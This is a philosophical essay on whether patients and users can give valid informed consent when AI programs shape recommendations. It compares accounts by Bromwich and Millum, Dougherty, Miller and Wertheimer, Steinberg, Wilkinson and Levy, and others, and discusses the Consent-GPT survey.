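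The woman's doctor presumably knows about the 15% risk and the option of watching the tumour. Almost anyone would consider both relevant and expect a surgeon to mention them. If he passed on only the recommendation, and the missing facts would have changed her mind, her consent is invalid on this view too. The two views disagree if he explained everything clearly and she didn't listen. Faden and Beauchamp would then doubt that she had authorised the operation, while Bromwich and Millum would treat her much as they treat Dawn.

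The test is harder to apply to the program's own part in the advice. The doctor knows that a program produced the recommendation, and some patients would care. But a patient who has never heard of such programs may not expect anyone to mention them, and then the requirement about expectations excuses the doctor's silence. If few hospitals tell patients about their software, few patients will come to expect it, so the test would excuse not telling them because it is common practice, which is close to the professional standard. The 2013 version avoided this problem because it depended only on what the consent-seeker knew and had reason to think would sway the person. Millum and Bromwich do say that researchers should find out what participants want to know, and they suggest that surgeons' success rates might turn out to be highly relevant even though doctors seldom volunteer them. A program's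 error rate for patients like the one deciding seems just as relevant.

Their list of requirements for understanding is much shorter. The person must understand that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They derive these requirements from what consent does. Consent changes what another person may do to her, so she has to know that she is making a change and what that change is.

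Automated systems can easily fail the first two requirements. A patient who taps "accept" under a recommendation may think she is confirming that she has read it, while the hospital treats the tap as permission to operate. If she finds an appointment already in her calendar, she may not realise that anyone is still waiting for her answer.

The third requirement depends on what the two people have communicated. Millum and Bromwich imagine Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor put "a needle" into his arm and is shocked when she uses a much larger one than he pictured. His consent covers that needle if they both took the word to mean any medical needle, but not if he took it to mean only the thin kind used for drawing blood. The program's word "removal" could mislead in the same way. If the woman thinks the surgeon will take out a lump, but he means to take out half the organ, she has not consented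 to the larger operation.

On this account, the patient does not have to understand how the program works, how likely the tumour is to spread or how often the operation does lasting harm to consent to the operation. These are facts about the operation's consequences or the reasons for it, and a person can agree to an act without understanding either. For example, someone can lend a friend her car for an hour without knowing where he is going.

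### When the vendor knows and the doctor does not

Suppose the program performs poorly for the woman's age group and overstates the danger. If her doctors watch the tumour, the real chance that it spreads is nearer 6% than 12%. Removal would then prevent at most six spreads among a hundred women like her, and would still leave fifteen with lasting harm. Suppose also that she would have chosen watching if she had known this. For Bromwich and Millum, whether her consent is valid depends on who knew that the program overstated the danger.

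If nobody knew, the case resembles the trial in which nobody had discovered risk C. Her doctor hid nothing, so he did not control her, and her consent can be valid even though she would have refused had she known the truth. But he must have presented the figure honestly. The researcher in that trial warned of possible unknown risks, and a doctor who says "your risk is 12%" as if it were a measurement gives no such warning.

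The answer is less clear if the company that sold the program knew about the weakness. Fraudulent disclosure requires the same party to ask for consent and hide a relevant fact. Under a strict reading, this case doesn't qualify, because the doctor who asks for consent doesn't know about the weakness and the company has no part in asking. Yet the company has knowingly helped to bring about an operation that the woman would have refused if she had known.

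The company's position is a little like that of the acquaintance who had read the unpublished study, and his silence did not invalidate anyone's consent. But he had no part in the trial. The company produced the figure, sold it for use in decisions like hers, and may have given the hospital an accuracy sheet that listed other weak groups and omitted hers. Readers would assume such a list was complete, so the company would have misled the hospital, and through it the woman. Bromwich and Millum also argue more broadly that whoever controls another person's decision about her own body, without her permission, undermines its voluntariness. This principle is not limited to whoever asked for consent, and it fits this case better than the narrow definition does. It implies that the woman's consent is invalid if the company had reason to think the weakness would sway patients.

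The surgeon would then be innocently mistaken about the patient's consent. Millum and Bromwich accept that someone can act permissibly on consent that he has good reason to think valid, as when a neighbour borrows a lawn blower from a woman who thought he had asked for her lawn mower. So the surgeon may have done nothing wrong by operating. The patient could still complain that the company took a decision away from her, a complaint she would not have if everyone had been ignorant.

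The hospital could have asked the company how the program performs in different age groups. Bromwich and Millum distinguish negligent ignorance from wilful ignorance. A consent-seeker exercises illegitimate control if she chooses not to learn something that she has reason to think would matter to the person. So a hospital that suspects a weakness, and avoids asking so that it will have nothing to tell patients, puts their consent in doubt, while one that never thought to ask has only been careless. Bromwich and Millum also discuss a researcher who signs a paid contract not to reveal a drug's risks and then tells participants that she has done so. They think she should never have signed, because she already owed participants the information. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that bought a program on terms that forbade it to tell patients about errors.

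Suppose the hospital's purchasing office has the error rates on file but the surgeon has never seen them. If the surgeon alone is the consent-seeker, he hides nothing and the woman's consent may be valid. If the hospital is the consent-seeker, it has failed to disclose information it had. Millum and Bromwich allow that a person can give consent to a collective body, and treating the hospital as the consent-seeker seems right here, because otherwise a hospital could protect the validity of its patients' consent by keeping its surgeons uninformed.

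Most surprisingly, this view implies that consent may be valid even when a doctor fails to disclose a risk she should have known about. Suppose several journals have reported the program's weakness in older patients, and most surgeons in the field have read about it, but the patient's surgeon has not. Bromwich and Millum discuss a researcher in this position and conclude that her disclosure is not fraudulent. Because she doesn't know about the risk, she gains no control over the participant by leaving it out. She has instead failed in her professional duty to know her field.

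On this account, the woman can complain that her surgeon was incompetent and blame him for neglecting his training, but she cannot complain that he operated without her permission. This position is consistent, but it also means that her consent is invalid if the surgeon reads the journals and keeps quiet, and not if he never reads them, even though she knows equally little in both cases.

It is also hard to tell negligence from wilful ignorance when surgeons use programs like this one. Any surgeon who uses them probably knows that they tend to do worse for some groups of patients than for others. If he knows this and never checks whether his patient belongs to such a group, it's debatable whether he overlooked the question or chose not to find out.

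### Dougherty's rival account

Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) gives a different reason why disclosure matters, and it changes the verdict on the negligent surgeon. Dougherty starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is injured taking a short cut across the site. Whether the officials can reply that he chose to walk there depends on whether they took reasonable care to warn him. Dougherty argues more generally that if someone fails in a duty to help another person decide, and that failure explains her choice, he cannot use the choice to justify what he does to her.

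The duty to help covers whatever the consent-seeker can reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty contrasts a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knew that radiation was dangerous, with one who does the same in 2000 without mentioning the danger. Only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher's silence made his consent invalid. A surgeon can reasonably be expected to know what the leading journals in his field have reported, so on Dougherty's account the woman's consent is invalid if his ignorance explains why she gave it. I find this more convincing than Bromwich and Millum's verdict, since patients ask surgeons for advice because surgeons are supposed to know such things.

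Dougherty also objects that "control" and "fraud" are the wrong words for much bad disclosure. He imagines a researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them. She fails her participants but doesn't control them. This objection is weaker because Bromwich and Millum define fraudulent disclosure broadly enough to include her, since she knows the facts, has reason to think them relevant and voluntarily leaves them out. Both accounts hold that she did wrong, but they disagree about what to call it.

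Dougherty requires more understanding than Bromwich and Millum do. In his main example, mortar fire has trapped a refugee under a collapsed shelter. A medic can pull her out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysing her, or wait for engineers who could free her safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse further and kill her first. He could also prop up the ruins with a beam that would crush her foot. They share no language, but he conveys by gestures that he could move her, and she gives a thumbs-up.

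The medic has done everything he can and has not deliberately withheld anything. The refugee knows that he is asking for her consent, how to answer and what he would do. Her consent appears to be valid by Bromwich and Millum's lists. Dougherty denies that it is valid, because she doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic should act in her best interests, as he would if she were unconscious, and should not treat her thumbs-up as settling the matter. This seems right, because the gesture can hardly express a preference between paralysis and a small risk of death when she has heard of neither.

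Dougherty concludes that a person must also be in a good enough position to choose, however much or little the consent-seeker can do to help. A surgical patient must know that there are major risks, roughly how large they are, and that there are alternatives. She can choose not to learn lesser details. If she has tried and failed to grasp exactly what a side effect involves, she can accept it knowing roughly how likely and how bad it is. The woman could therefore give valid consent without understanding the program or the statistics, but she would have to know that she could have the tumour monitored instead of having surgery.

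The consent-seeker's duties also depend on what he has noticed. An information sheet may be enough for a low-risk study, but if a participant says she doesn't follow it, the researcher may have to talk it through with her. Software can provide a lot of evidence that someone may not have understood. If a hospital's app records that the woman skipped the page about lasting harm, by Dougherty's reasoning the hospital has grounds to raise it with her before operating.

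The philosopher Stephen Kershnar objected to Dougherty's account in a 2021 comment on a University at Buffalo discussion page. He argued that valid consent depends only on the consent-giver's state of mind and how it relates to what happens to her. If a third party gives her the information, she is as well informed as if the doctor had given it, and whether the doctor did his duty does not affect the validity of her consent.

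Dougherty can accept the example. On his account, a doctor's failure invalidates consent only if it explains why the patient consented. If the woman learned about the 15% from a chatbot at home and agreed with that in mind, her doctor's silence does not explain her decision. The doctor behaved badly, but her consent is valid, as it is for Bromwich and Millum's patient who already knew about the hidden risk.

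Kershnar's general premise is harder to accept. The two drug-trial participants have the same beliefs about the drug, so if validity depended only on what they knew, either both consents would be valid or neither would. He could say that the researcher who hid C wronged her participant in some other way, but then he would have to accept that a researcher can conceal a serious risk and still obtain valid consent.

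Kershnar also asks what makes someone's position "good enough", and he is dissatisfied with the answers he considers. For Dougherty, the threshold has to protect people without preventing exchanges they value. Like Beauchamp and Childress's threshold, it varies with the decision and leaves room for disagreement about where it falls.

### Sreenivasan, and whether the requirement is too thin

Gopal Sreenivasan criticized the demand for full understanding before Bromwich and Millum did. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he argues that the demand wrongly turns an ethical aspiration into a minimum standard, makes researchers solely responsible for comprehension, and would force them to stop many ethical studies. He holds that consent can be valid even if the participant doesn't comprehend what the researcher had to disclose.

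Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, reconstructs Sreenivasan's reasoning and rejects part of it. On her reconstruction, understanding lets people protect their own interests. If an independent committee has found that a trial's likely benefits to participants outweigh its risks, their interests are already protected, so consenting without understanding does them no harm. Bromwich replies that very few trials meet this condition, because most add scans, biopsies or blood draws that help the research and not the patient. Sreenivasan also suggests treating consent given without understanding the same way as refusal without understanding. Bromwich answers that a patient who refuses without understanding may miss a benefit, but nobody has violated her rights, whereas a surgeon who operates without valid consent violates the patient's rights.

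A hospital might use Sreenivasan's reasoning to argue that patients who follow a program approved by experts are safe whether or not they understand it. That might be true of a program that chooses between two equally good antibiotics, but it is not true for the woman, because no committee can say that removal is in her interests without deciding for her how much worse a spread would be than lasting harm.

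Critics can object that Bromwich and Millum ask too little of people who face serious risks. Bromwich and Millum raise this problem themselves with the example of Billy, whose doctor proposes to implant an experimental device in his brain to treat his epilepsy. The doctor explains it properly, but Billy stares out of the window, barely skims the consent form and asks nothing. Billy knows that surgeons will open his skull, and on Bromwich and Millum's account that may be enough for valid consent. Bromwich and Millum still think it would be wrong to go ahead, as most people would.

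One of their replies is that Billy's doctor may not have disclosed properly if the form was too complex for Billy. Their more important reply is that doctors and researchers have a duty of care as well as a duty to obtain valid consent. The duty of care includes helping people make decisions that fit their values. It is weaker than the duty to obtain consent, but it grows with the stakes, so a surgeon who offers a first-in-human implant must do far more to meet it than someone who recruits donors for a store of blood samples. In cases like Billy's, they think, doctors should sometimes test what the patient has understood.

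A test of understanding is only as good as the idea of understanding it relies on. Bair, in *Grammar of ‘understanding’ in informed consent* (2026), points out that hospitals treat understanding as a private mental state that follows from receiving information, and that philosophers who debate how much of it patients need have not settled what kind of concept it is. A woman might correctly repeat that 15% of patients suffer lasting harm without knowing how that harm would affect her working day.

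Duties of care explain why nobody should operate on Billy yet, but on that account the wrong would be a failure to look after him. Dougherty can say more directly that Billy cannot yet permit the operation. In a hospital the difference may matter little in practice, since either way the surgeon has to stop and make sure Billy understands.

Requiring so little understanding matters more when people get automated advice without a professional involved. Bromwich and Millum can require so little partly because a doctor with a duty of care is there to notice a patient like Billy. The man who moved his savings on a website's recommendation may have had no one to do this. If he skimmed a clear page of warnings, the operator hid nothing from him and may owe him no further help, so nobody has to find out whether he understood the risk.

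## Third view: fair terms and sound institutions can validate an uninformed choice

Bromwich and Millum hold that a duty of care, separate from consent, protects people who misunderstand an offer. Some philosophers instead think decent treatment is part of what makes consent valid. On their view, a person can validly agree to something she has not fully understood, as long as the other party treated her fairly or the institutions around the decision protect her.

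### Fair dealing in place of full understanding

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, colleagues in bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed this view in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) as an alternative to Faden and Beauchamp's. A tribute to Wertheimer on the blog of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, retells their argument through two trials.

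Suppose researchers compare two standard treatments for depression that they expect to have similar risks and benefits. They explain clearly that chance will decide who gets which treatment, but some patients still believe that the doctor will pick the better one for them. Ethicists call this mistake the therapeutic misconception. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to reject these patients' consent. The patients heard a fair explanation and chose to join, and the trial gives them roughly what they would have had from ordinary care.

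Now suppose the trial compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. A patient with the same misconception may not realize that she might receive no active treatment. Miller and Wertheimer hold that her consent is invalid because her mistake keeps her from seeing a serious disadvantage. They require more for valid consent here than Bromwich and Millum, who might accept her consent if the researchers had explained everything properly.

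Miller and Wertheimer object that requiring substantial understanding every time can hurt the people the rule is meant to respect. If researchers exclude a confused patient from the comparison of standard treatments, she loses something she wanted that was unlikely to harm her. Researchers lose too, because they can't tell in advance whose consent will count, and checking every participant's grasp of a low-risk study takes a lot of resources for little benefit. Miller and Wertheimer therefore require more understanding when people stand to lose more compared with ordinary care, and they write that "autonomy is not the decisive consideration in the validity of consent." Researchers must still always try in good faith to explain the study in plain language, and an ethics committee must still review its risks.

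Even Faden and Beauchamp later moved partway toward this view. BioEdge's *Have we gone too far with informed consent?* reports that they and Nancy Kass argued that some health research does not ethically require full informed consent, and that a slow consent process can harm patients by delaying knowledge that would improve their care. But this claim concerns when researchers may do without full consent, and a person can accept it without changing her mind about what full consent is.

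The PRIM&R tribute praises the fair transaction model but doubts that low risk should excuse this misunderstanding. People who join a study ought to know that they are in one, and that its procedures follow a fixed protocol instead of their own needs. Some people would mind being studied even if it did them no harm. Miller and Wertheimer could answer that a fair transaction has to fit the person's preferences and values, so researchers should take more care with anyone who would mind. Researchers would then have to find out who minds, which brings back some of the checking the model was meant to avoid.

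Of the woman's options, only removal risks lasting harm, so under the fair transaction model her surgeon would have to make sure she understood this. A doctor whose program had chosen between two blood-pressure tablets with nearly identical effects would have to do much less to make sure the patient understood the choice.

In the trials, an ethics committee with no stake in the research judges the risk, whereas in the woman's case the program supplies the figures. If the program overstates the danger of watching, removal looks more beneficial than it is, and her doctor may feel entitled to check her understanding less carefully. The error would then both mislead her and weaken the safeguard against it. To avoid this, somebody other than the program has to judge how much is at stake.

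### Agreeing to something that will change

Miller and Wertheimer assume that somebody knows roughly what is on offer, but the philosopher Etye Steinberg considers cases in which nobody does. Some AI systems change how they work after people have agreed to use them, so nobody can know at the moment of consent what they are agreeing to. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) and concludes that fully informed consent to such systems is impossible.

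Radical ignorance differs from ignorance of the undiscovered risk D in Bromwich and Millum's drug trials, because D was already a fact about the drug and better research might have found it. No research today could establish how a program will behave after it learns from patients who are not yet ill. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) makes a related point, partly about personal data. People ordinarily consent to a particular purpose, with a reasonable idea of the likely outcomes and the possibility of withdrawing. All three are hard to maintain when AI systems pass through many companies and stages of development.

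If the woman chooses removal, she mostly escapes this problem, because the program made one recommendation and surgeons know what the operation involves. Watching would expose her to it far more. If the hospital uses the program to read her scans every year and decide when to call her back, she is agreeing to ten years of advice from a system that its makers may update many times. In the sixth year, it may use a threshold that nobody had thought of when she agreed.

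Steinberg points out that people also face radical ignorance where no AI is involved, and that in some of these cases they still seem able to give informed consent. His explanation is that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed when institutions protect people's autonomy in the right ways. Without that protection, the same ignorance can undermine consent.

Medical research plausibly has institutions sound enough to validate an uninformed choice. Nobody can tell a volunteer in an early trial everything that will happen to her, but a committee has reviewed the study and she can leave at any point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this right to withdraw protects participants from domination, or subjection to someone else's arbitrary control. It lets the volunteer reconsider her decision as new facts emerge. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out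 of an AI-Driven Future?* argues that long, jargon-filled forms have left research participants under-informed for years. If their consent has still been valid, the protections around the studies must have made up for the forms.

Someone who accepts an app's terms of service usually has much weaker protection. The company may be free to change the service, probably without independent review. Health tools can have the same weakness. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* reports that patients in sub-Saharan Africa sometimes use diagnostic systems directly on their phones, with no explanation in the software of what it is doing and a broken chain of accountability for its output.

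Since Steinberg asks for protection of autonomy, an institution that only kept people from harm would not satisfy him. At the start, the hospital would at least have to tell the woman under observation that the program will change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keren and Lev hold that consent based on poor understanding is still valid if the person knows their understanding is poor and withholds judgement accordingly. The hospital would also have to go back to her when a change affected her care. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?*, a companion piece from a company that hosts AI models, recommends replacing the single click of agreement with permission that people revisit as a system's abilities grow. Frequent requests would probably lead patients to approve them without reading them, so the hospital would do better to ask only when an update changes something like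 who gets called back.

### Information on request

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill would accept even less than this. They regard consent procedures largely as a defence against deceit, coercion and other abuse, and as a way to restore trust in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from their work an argument that neither purpose requires doctors to disclose all risks or patients to understand them. On this argument, patients only need ready access to the relevant information in case they suspect abuse. Taylor also thinks there may be reason to give people the opportunity to look at the information.

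Access to information about a program can protect even people who never request it. A suspicious patient who obtains the program's error rates for each age group may expose a weakness that affects thousands of others, and a vendor that expects such requests has a reason to fix weaknesses before anyone asks.

But access does little for a patient who suspects nothing. The woman has no reason to ask how the program performs at her age, and if nobody has mentioned watching as an option, she won't look it up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a defence against abuse also cannot explain why a doctor must go over a crucial risk again with a patient who has misunderstood it. Access on request works best for facts that outsiders can check for a patient, such as error rates and records of updates, but it works badly for the existence of an alternative and the nature of the lasting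 harm, which she has to weigh herself.

### What the hospital, the vendor and the regulator would have to do

On this view, the woman would not need to understand the program if other people had done their part. Her surgeon would have to explain watching and the 15% risk, check that she understood them, and keep treating her if she refused. The hospital would have to test the program on its own past patients, including those of her age, and authorize someone to switch it off, and it could not punish surgeons for departing from the recommendation. The vendor would have to report the program's known weaknesses and warn the hospital before changing it, and it could not tune the wording to sell more operations. The regulator would have to check the vendor's claims before the program went on sale and again after major updates, and have the power to withdraw it.

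Some of these safeguards are not yet in place. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, European patients must rely on older rules for medical devices and on whatever checks their hospital makes.

A hospital might try to do its part by adding a page about the software to the consent form. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* criticises this practice. Consent forms now also cover billing permissions, security and disclosures required by state law, and patients rarely read or understand them. The article argues that many medical decisions are justified by how well the people in charge balance benefit and fairness, not by patients' consent. The choice of which program to buy seems to be one of these decisions, so the woman's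 signature would not justify buying a bad one.

### An institution that decides well, but in her place

A hospital could meet nearly all of these conditions and still make the decision for her. Suppose its tests are thorough, the vendor hides nothing, and a committee of excellent surgeons adopts a rule that everyone whose risk of spread exceeds 10% should have removal. Patients hear a fair summary and almost all agree. But the committee has already decided, for every patient, how many cases of lasting harm are worth accepting to prevent one case of spread.

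The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for anyone who bases consent on non-domination. Some health systems may already monitor doctors so closely that the doctors could not mistreat patients with impunity, yet most people think those doctors must still ask for consent. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* uses the same idea of freedom to argue that hospitals may relax informed consent only if patients' decisions remain voluntary, and that some uses of opaque programs can meet this test under specific conditions.

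Steinberg's requirement that institutions protect autonomy suggests a reply. The committee protected patients' health but left them very little to decide, so its hospital would not qualify. It would have to explain the trade-off to the woman in terms she could follow and accept either answer. This reply seems right, but it gives up much of what set the view apart. Good institutions can spare her from judging whether the program's 12% is reliable, since experts can do that better than she can, but she still has to know what she is choosing between. On that point the view ends up close to Dougherty's.

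### Telling a sound institution from a failing one

The woman also cannot inspect the hospital. To a patient in the waiting room, a hospital that tests its software looks the same as one that bought it after a good sales presentation. Doctors' confidence is a poor guide. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025) notes that many people once thought medical practice was ethical enough without formal rights for patients. Opinion shifted partly because Henry Beecher documented researchers' failure to tell patients about risks.

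Israel (2024) argues that valid consent requires justified trust that the other party will act only within the limits of what the person agreed to. The argument mainly concerns sex, but a patient under anaesthetic depends on the same kind of trust. If it also applies to hospitals, the woman needs a better reason to trust hers than a clean lobby.

Defenders of the institutional view must therefore say whether validity depends on how good the hospital is or on how good it appears to the patient. If it depends on appearances, a badly run hospital with a fine reputation can obtain valid consent, and the institutions no longer protect patients. If it depends on the facts, two patients with the same evidence may both say yes, and only one of them gives valid consent. This is less strange than it sounds, since the two participants in Bromwich and Millum's drug trials also had the same beliefs. But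 a surgeon may then operate without valid consent and have no way of knowing, because the fault lies in a test that the hospital's purchasing office never ran.

The facts seem the better basis, but patients still need evidence of them. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* describes Pickering's proposal for "trust-based consent", in which an organisation must keep showing people that it deserves their trust. But an organisation can fake trustworthiness, so published results from an outside inspector would be better evidence than anything the hospital says about itself.

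### What the law can do when the conditions are missing

Courts and legislators have to decide what to do with agreements when consent is doubtful. *Disconsents*, by the legal scholars Levinson and Pozen (2026), surveys how American law has responded to this problem in fields from online contracts to plea bargains.

The most common response to uninformed consent is to lower the standard, which Levinson and Pozen call "defining consent down". Courts treat a click as a contract even if the customer had no idea what it said. Levinson and Pozen accept that there are reasons for this, since imperfect consent is still some evidence of what people want, and commerce would suffer if customers could easily challenge every contract. Chomanski and Lauwaert even defend uninformed online consent, with caveats, by appealing to a right not to know. But a law that accepts any click defeats most of the purposes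 of asking for consent. The fair transaction model requires more understanding as the stakes rise, unlike a rule that accepts any click, though it can also look like a way of lowering the standard.

Legislators can also strengthen the rules of consent. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer want whoever designs a consent process to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the terms that matter. Under such a rule, the website that moved the man's savings would have had to show that he understood the fund's risk. Miller and Wertheimer's complaint applies here too, because people who failed the test would lose an offer that might have suited them. Levinson and Pozen doubt that better consent rules will usually be enough to protect vulnerable people, and think reformers must also address the background conditions, such as imbalances of power, that make consent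 questionable.

The remaining strategy is to stop relying on consent and regulate the outcome. A legislature can ban unfair terms or certain uses of data, or require technology firms to act in their users' interests as a trustee would. Such bans take the choice away from people who would knowingly have accepted the banned terms. For this reason, Levinson and Pozen recommend replacing consent only where it serves some other goal that regulation can reach at reasonable cost. They give data privacy as a likely example. Consent is harder to replace where it is part of what makes a practice acceptable. They put sex in this group, and surgery on a competent adult seems to belong there too.

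The same hospital visit can call for both approaches. A legislature could restrict what the hospital does with the woman's scans without asking her to read anything, and it could forbid hospitals to use programs that nobody has tested on patients her age, but neither rule would determine whether she has the operation.

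## Two opposed views on whether depending on a machine supports or undermines choice

In the accounts so far, advice comes from outside a person, and she decides for herself. If people ordinarily reason with one another's help, a patient who relies on a program may be doing nothing unusual. Some philosophers think such support can make a choice more her own. Critics think a machine can take over people's choices while they still feel free.

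### Reasoning with other people

Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, defend the supportive view. They hold that when someone makes a decision, other people often do part of the weighing. On the usual picture, advice can improve a decision, but someone buying a car, for example, hears what her friends think and then weighs it all up alone.

Their model comes from research on distributed cognition, which is thinking shared among several people and their instruments. The crew of a large ship can dock it safely even though no member has all the navigational knowledge. In some couples, one partner remembers birthdays and the other remembers bills. Psychologists have found that people believe they understand how a zip or a flush toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. One interpretation is that people count what others know as their own knowledge.

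Wilkinson and Levy extend this to values. Someone can be committed to equality with only a vague idea of what it requires, and fill in the details by watching and talking to people she takes to share her values. A patient also has to work out what her values imply for an operation she has never had. Wilkinson and Levy argue that her decision may fail to express her values because she made it alone.

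They apply the model to a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who has recently divorced. Her doctor would explain the options, then pause to ask whether she has talked big decisions through with anyone before. He would also ask what she wants from him, such as the bare facts, help working out her priorities, a recommendation, or a decision on her behalf. He should encourage her to use the support she normally relies on, but he must not insist.

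Wilkinson and Levy argue that a patient's decision to have surgery can be her own even if she would have refused without her sister's persuasion, because guidance often changes decisions. They consider what kind of influence it was and its place in the patient's life. Some influence is inappropriate, since it can press people into acting on values they do not hold. Wilkinson and Levy admit that doctors rarely know a patient well enough to tell which influence is inappropriate, and that the same parental advice might help one patient and overwhelm another.

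They also set limits on dependence. If everyone waited for others to settle what their values required, nobody would settle it. People who rely on others normally pay attention to whether an adviser is competent and means them well. The advisers must also share the person's values and respect her enough to listen. The program in the invented case meets these conditions poorly. It produced one recommendation without any information about what the woman cares about, and she had no chance to respond. So the theory shows that dependence need not make a choice less her own, but it does not show that everything she depends on supports her.

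### Language models as support for consent

A conversational program can at least respond to the patient. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose using language models, the technology behind chatbots, in medical consent. The patient first discusses her goals and values with her doctor. She then talks to a clinically validated program in her own time about the treatment and what matters to her. The program writes a report on her questions, worries and anything she seems not to have understood. The doctor reads the report and goes back over those points with her before confirming her consent.

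Patients often don't ask questions they think are too trivial for a busy doctor, and they may be more willing to ask a program. The program could also explain the treatment in their own language or help them prepare to talk with their family. The most ambitious use would be to help patients make their values precise. For example, a woman who says she wants to stay independent might answer the program's questions and work out whether she fears a weak hand more than a spreading tumour.

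The same conversation could also determine her choice. Allen and colleagues warn that the order and wording of the questions might suggest how much quality of life to give up for a longer life. This is especially worrying when a patient has no settled preference and would form one by choosing. They suggest that the program present several ways of weighing competing values and ask patients for their own reasons. They worry, too, that commercial interests could shape the design and that patients might treat a computer as more objective than their own judgment.

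Their main defence is that somebody always has to put the facts in some order. Doctors do this too, and drug marketing and payment for each procedure can influence them. Hospitals can audit a program's wording far more thoroughly than a doctor's. This is a good reason to prefer an audited program to an unaudited one, but patients benefit only if somebody does the audit.

It is hard to tell from patients' choices alone whether the program supported or steered them. If patients who used it chose surgery less often than others, the program might have put them off, or they might have understood the risks better. Allen and colleagues propose checking whether a patient's choice matches the priorities she stated earlier, whether she sticks to it on reflection, and whether she can explain it in terms of her own values. They would also test what she remembers and ask whether the decision felt like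 hers. They expect well-supported patients to question initial recommendations more often.

Their own theory poses a problem for these checks. If a patient's values become precise only in conversation, what she told her doctor beforehand may be too vague to compare with her final choice. A patient whom the program had skilfully steered would probably also feel satisfied and explain her choice well, because the program would have supplied her reasons. Allen and colleagues also want hospitals to monitor the program for slanted framing, loaded language and unbalanced follow-up questions. This monitoring seems more informative, because it doesn't depend on the patient noticing that anything is wrong.

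Their guidelines ask hospitals to make the program a routine but optional part of consent, and to design it to work alongside the family and friends a patient already relies on. Doctors should oversee the process and remain available to patients. Hospitals should also set out what the program is and isn't suitable for, and adapt it to different decisions and groups of patients.

### What the public thinks of Consent-GPT

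The British figures Koliou and colleagues cite on AI-supported consent match those in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), a survey by researchers who had proposed a program of this kind called Consent-GPT. They recruited 416 people and excluded 40, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. They randomly assigned the remaining 376 to one of three stories about Robin, a patient who needs their gallbladder removed. Depending on the story, Robin discusses the operation with the surgeon, a junior doctor or Consent-GPT. Everyone read the same conversation, written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In each story, the surgeon checks the paperwork before operating.

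About 63% of participants strongly agreed that Robin's consent was valid when the AI had sought it, compared with 89% for the junior doctor and 86% for the surgeon. On average, participants rated their trust in doctors to give accurate medical advice at 8.4 out of 10 and their trust in specialised medical AI at 4.1. One participant wrote that consent given to the AI "feels less meaningful than giving consent to a real person".

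Participants also judged whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital after a known complication. If Robin had heard about the risk beforehand, the median answer on a scale from 0 to 100 was 20 for Consent-GPT and 10 for either doctor. If Robin had not, it was 81 for Consent-GPT, 71 for the junior doctor and 75 for the surgeon. The answers depended far more on whether Robin had been told about the risk than on which of the three Robin had spoken to.

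Because the conversation was the same in all three stories, the survey mostly measured how people react to being told that a machine was involved. It can't show whether patients would understand more, or choose better, with such a program. People preferred the doctors even though Robin could use the app for two weeks and had only ten minutes with either doctor, on the morning of the operation, which should have favoured the app. Public acceptance may matter to hospitals that want to use such a program, but it doesn't show whether the program supports a patient's choice or steers it.

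### How dependence might undermine a choice

Critics worry that a machine can change what people want without their noticing. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, make this argument about social robots, which smile, hesitate or hold a person's gaze so that people respond to them as they would to one another. Berzuk and colleagues argue that if a robot's design prompts a person to do something and she feels that her own motives led her to do it, she has not consented "no matter how informed the user is", because the decision was never truly hers.

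Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue a tedious task. The participants knew that they could stop at any time, but almost half obeyed the robot. This shows that knowing they can stop doesn't always enable people to do so. But many of the participants protested, so they evidently noticed the pressure, and the experiment is weak evidence about influence that people mistake for their own motives. Berzuk and colleagues also report that people respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to a figure on a screen, which makes their case weaker for written advice.

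A study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, fits the argument better. People who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own beliefs. If a chatbot can shift people's opinions, it might also change how much a patient minds the risk of lasting harm.

Wilkinson and Levy could accept this finding and still disagree with Berzuk and colleagues about what it means. Suppose a patient talks to an adviser, comes to care more about preventing a spread, and regards this as her own conclusion. For Wilkinson and Levy, people normally work out what they value this way. For Berzuk and colleagues, her consent is invalid if the influence was hidden from her and the decision was not really hers. Applied strictly, their principle would invalidate many choices shaped by parents and friends,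 since few people can trace where their convictions came from. But if Wilkinson and Levy counted every such influence as support, they would have to excuse clever advertising too.

Blumenthal-Barby asks what the person would think of the influence if she knew how it worked, and this question separates these cases better. A patient might not mind learning that her sister had persuaded her by reminding her how she coped with an earlier illness, but she would probably object to learning that a company had tuned its program's questions to sell more operations.

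Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, examines decisions that may change the person who makes them. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called it "opting" when a person faces such a decision as her own, knowing that it is hard to undo and means giving up another possible life. A person can also drift, taking small steps until she is committed without ever having faced the choice. Ji argues that AI advice can make drifting look like opting. A ranking or a probability makes an open future look like a list of known options, and the person picks the best one without asking what sort of life it would bring.

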